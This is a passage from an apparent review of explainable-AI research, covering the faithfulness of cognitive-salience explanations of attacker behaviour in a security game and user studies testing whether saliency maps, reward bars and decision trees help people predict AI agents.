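They then compared aggressive model runs, which attacked on at least 95% of trials, with the more cautious ones. They had predicted that warnings would influence the aggressive runs less, and when a warning appeared, its salience was indeed lower in those runs. When none appeared, the signal's salience was about equal in the two groups in the first of four rounds and then became higher in the aggressive runs.

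Cranford and colleagues explained both results by which past trials the model recalls. When a warning has little influence, the model also recalls trials without one, in which attacks always succeeded, so it overestimates the value of attacking. When no warning appears and the signal has a strong influence, the model relies even more on memories of those successful attacks.

Cranford and colleagues measured these saliences only in the model. They assumed that the model accurately reflects human decision-making, and called for experiments with people to validate the results. A good match to attack rates cannot establish that the model decides as people do, just as matching a network's moves cannot establish which features the network uses.

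Another study of the game offers some independent support. About 23% of the people who attacked on at least 95% of trials said that they ignored the signal, and a model without that feature predicted aggressive attackers better. But most of the aggressive players did not report ignoring it. Someone who ignored the signal should also show low salience whether or not a warning appears, while the aggressive runs showed higher salience than the cautious ones when there was no warning. Comparing a person with a network through two memory models therefore requires evidence that each model is faithful to the person or network it represents.

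### Tests with users

An explanation may help people predict an agent even if it is not faithful, and a faithful one may be too hard to use, so usefulness needs a separate test. In the COGLE project's test, described in *Explaining autonomous drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) asked people which of two AI-controlled drones was better for each mission. The explanations described what each drone did and why, based on its competencies, and marked risks on a map. Explanations given after the decision had only a small effect in teaching people to identify the better drone themselves. Stefik and colleagues suggested that explanations would be more useful before the decision, as support for making it.

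This study tested the project's explanations more broadly, not cognitive salience alone, so salience on its own might do better or worse. The prototype salience displays made considerable demands on users. Somers and colleagues said the StarCraft display relied on the user to draw the proper inferences.

Other research suggests that this is hard to achieve. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood an agent that chose which quarter of a map to attack. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, one saw both, and one saw no explanation. Only the people who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation, and all four groups were inconsistent at predicting its next move.

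Dodge and colleagues later added a routine to their explanations of a different agent. In the routine, people predicted what should happen, watched what did happen, and then explained why. People who followed it found more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning and reported fewer false ones than people who had the same explanations alone. This suggests that a salience display might also work better if users had to make a prediction before seeing it.

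A test of these explanations should ask people to predict the agent itself. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), participants saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree that stood in for the agent, and had to infer the tree's choice. A perfect score would show that they could read the tree, but they could still be wrong about the agent.

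The team does not appear to have published a user test of cognitive salience. In 2024, Thomson and colleagues proposed a dashboard that would use salience to alert security analysts to possible mistakes, but said its viability as a tool needed more research.

Other researchers have begun to use cognitive models to study the people who receive explanations. Lim (2026) modelled how people use feature importance to anticipate an AI's decisions, and noted that in recent user evaluations, explanations still do not reliably improve understanding and decisions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) identified seven strategies that people use to reason from explanations given as rules or feature weights. Such models could help predict how people would use or misread salience values, which resemble feature weights.
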